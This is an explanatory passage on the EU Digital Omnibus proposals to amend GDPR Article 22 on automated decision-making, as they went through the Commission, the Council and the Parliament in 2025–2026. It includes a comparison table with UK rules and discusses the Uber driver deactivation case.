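The European Commission proposed a smaller change on 19 November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus, which the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes as a simplification measure. The Commission's version of Article 22, which the Council of the EU reproduced in its February 2026 working draft, replaced the wording about a right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that such decisions may be taken only on the three existing grounds. It also let a controller rely on the contract ground "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

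The second change would settle the dispute about the contract exception in favour of Helbing's reading, under which the decision has to be necessary but its automation does not. According to the accompanying recital, a controller with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. The Commission did not propose changing the safeguards in paragraph 3.

The proposal did not change the word "solely", so the SCHUFA ruling and the regulators' criteria would still apply. They would matter less, however, because a bank that can easily use the contract exception doesn't need to prove that Tom's review was meaningful. In that respect the proposal would bring EU law closer to Britain's, while keeping a closed list of grounds.

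Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec applied the change to the Amsterdam case about Uber's drivers. They point out that a driver can now argue that an automated deactivation wasn't necessary because a person could have decided just as effectively. Under the proposal, that argument would no longer be enough by itself, so Uber would find it easier to justify automated fraud detection. They also expect workers to find it harder to get their data, because an employer could refuse a request on the ground that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute.

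Their point about access is more worrying. Uber would still have had to show that each deactivation was necessary for the contract and provide the safeguards in paragraph 3. The three drivers who won might well have won on that ground instead, since Uber could not show that it had heard them. But they would first have had to find out how the decision was made. The platform work directive now gives such drivers a separate claim to a human decision, which an ordinary warehouse worker like Lena doesn't have.

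Member states resisted the new Article 22 from the start, and the Council's first draft dropped the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed this as a sign that policymakers were listening, but still called for the whole package to be rejected.

The Council of the EU's *Explanatory Note* (2026), dated 17 April, then presented a compromise that restored half of the change. It keeps the prohibition with limited exceptions, as several governments had demanded, but a recital would make clear that the contract exception can apply even when a human could also take the decision. The draft of 22 June, in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), has a recital to the same effect. A recital can't override the article, but nothing in Article 22 contradicts this one, so a court would probably follow it.

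The table compares how the four sets of rules apply to a bank that wants to refuse loans automatically. Under all of them, the applicant can ask for a person to look at the refusal afterwards.

| Rules | Starting point | Does it matter that an employee could have decided? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR today | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Disputed |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Allowed, but only on three grounds | No, according to the article |
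| Council's draft, June 2026 | Prohibited, with limited exceptions | No, according to a recital |
| UK, since February 2026 | Generally allowed, with safeguards | No |

The compromise annoyed people who wanted a bolder reform. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a June commentary, Truth on the Market complained that what was left of the reforms it had supported had largely moved into recitals and regulators' guidance. A group of business federations called the Council's text of 18 June "unacceptable" in their *Joint Business Statement* (2026) because it had moved away from genuine simplification. Both objected to the package as a whole. The recital on Article 22 gives banks most of what the Commission had offered them, so they lost less on this point than the complaints suggest.

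The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Lexie White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but doesn't mention automated decisions. Article 22 was apparently no longer contested by then.

The Parliament could reopen it. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal, and members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to *Ranking* by noyb, the privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports, citing noyb, that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, centre-left members have so far defended the existing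 ones, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. Those positions are on the package in general, and noyb campaigns against it.

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission can't begin negotiations until the Parliament has its own position, and in November 2026 it was still discussing the proposal. In March, the EU's heads of government called for agreement on all the pending simplification packages before the end of the year. Agreement on this one now looks very unlikely, so in December 2026 banks and employers in the EU are still subject to the Article 22 that has applied since 2018.
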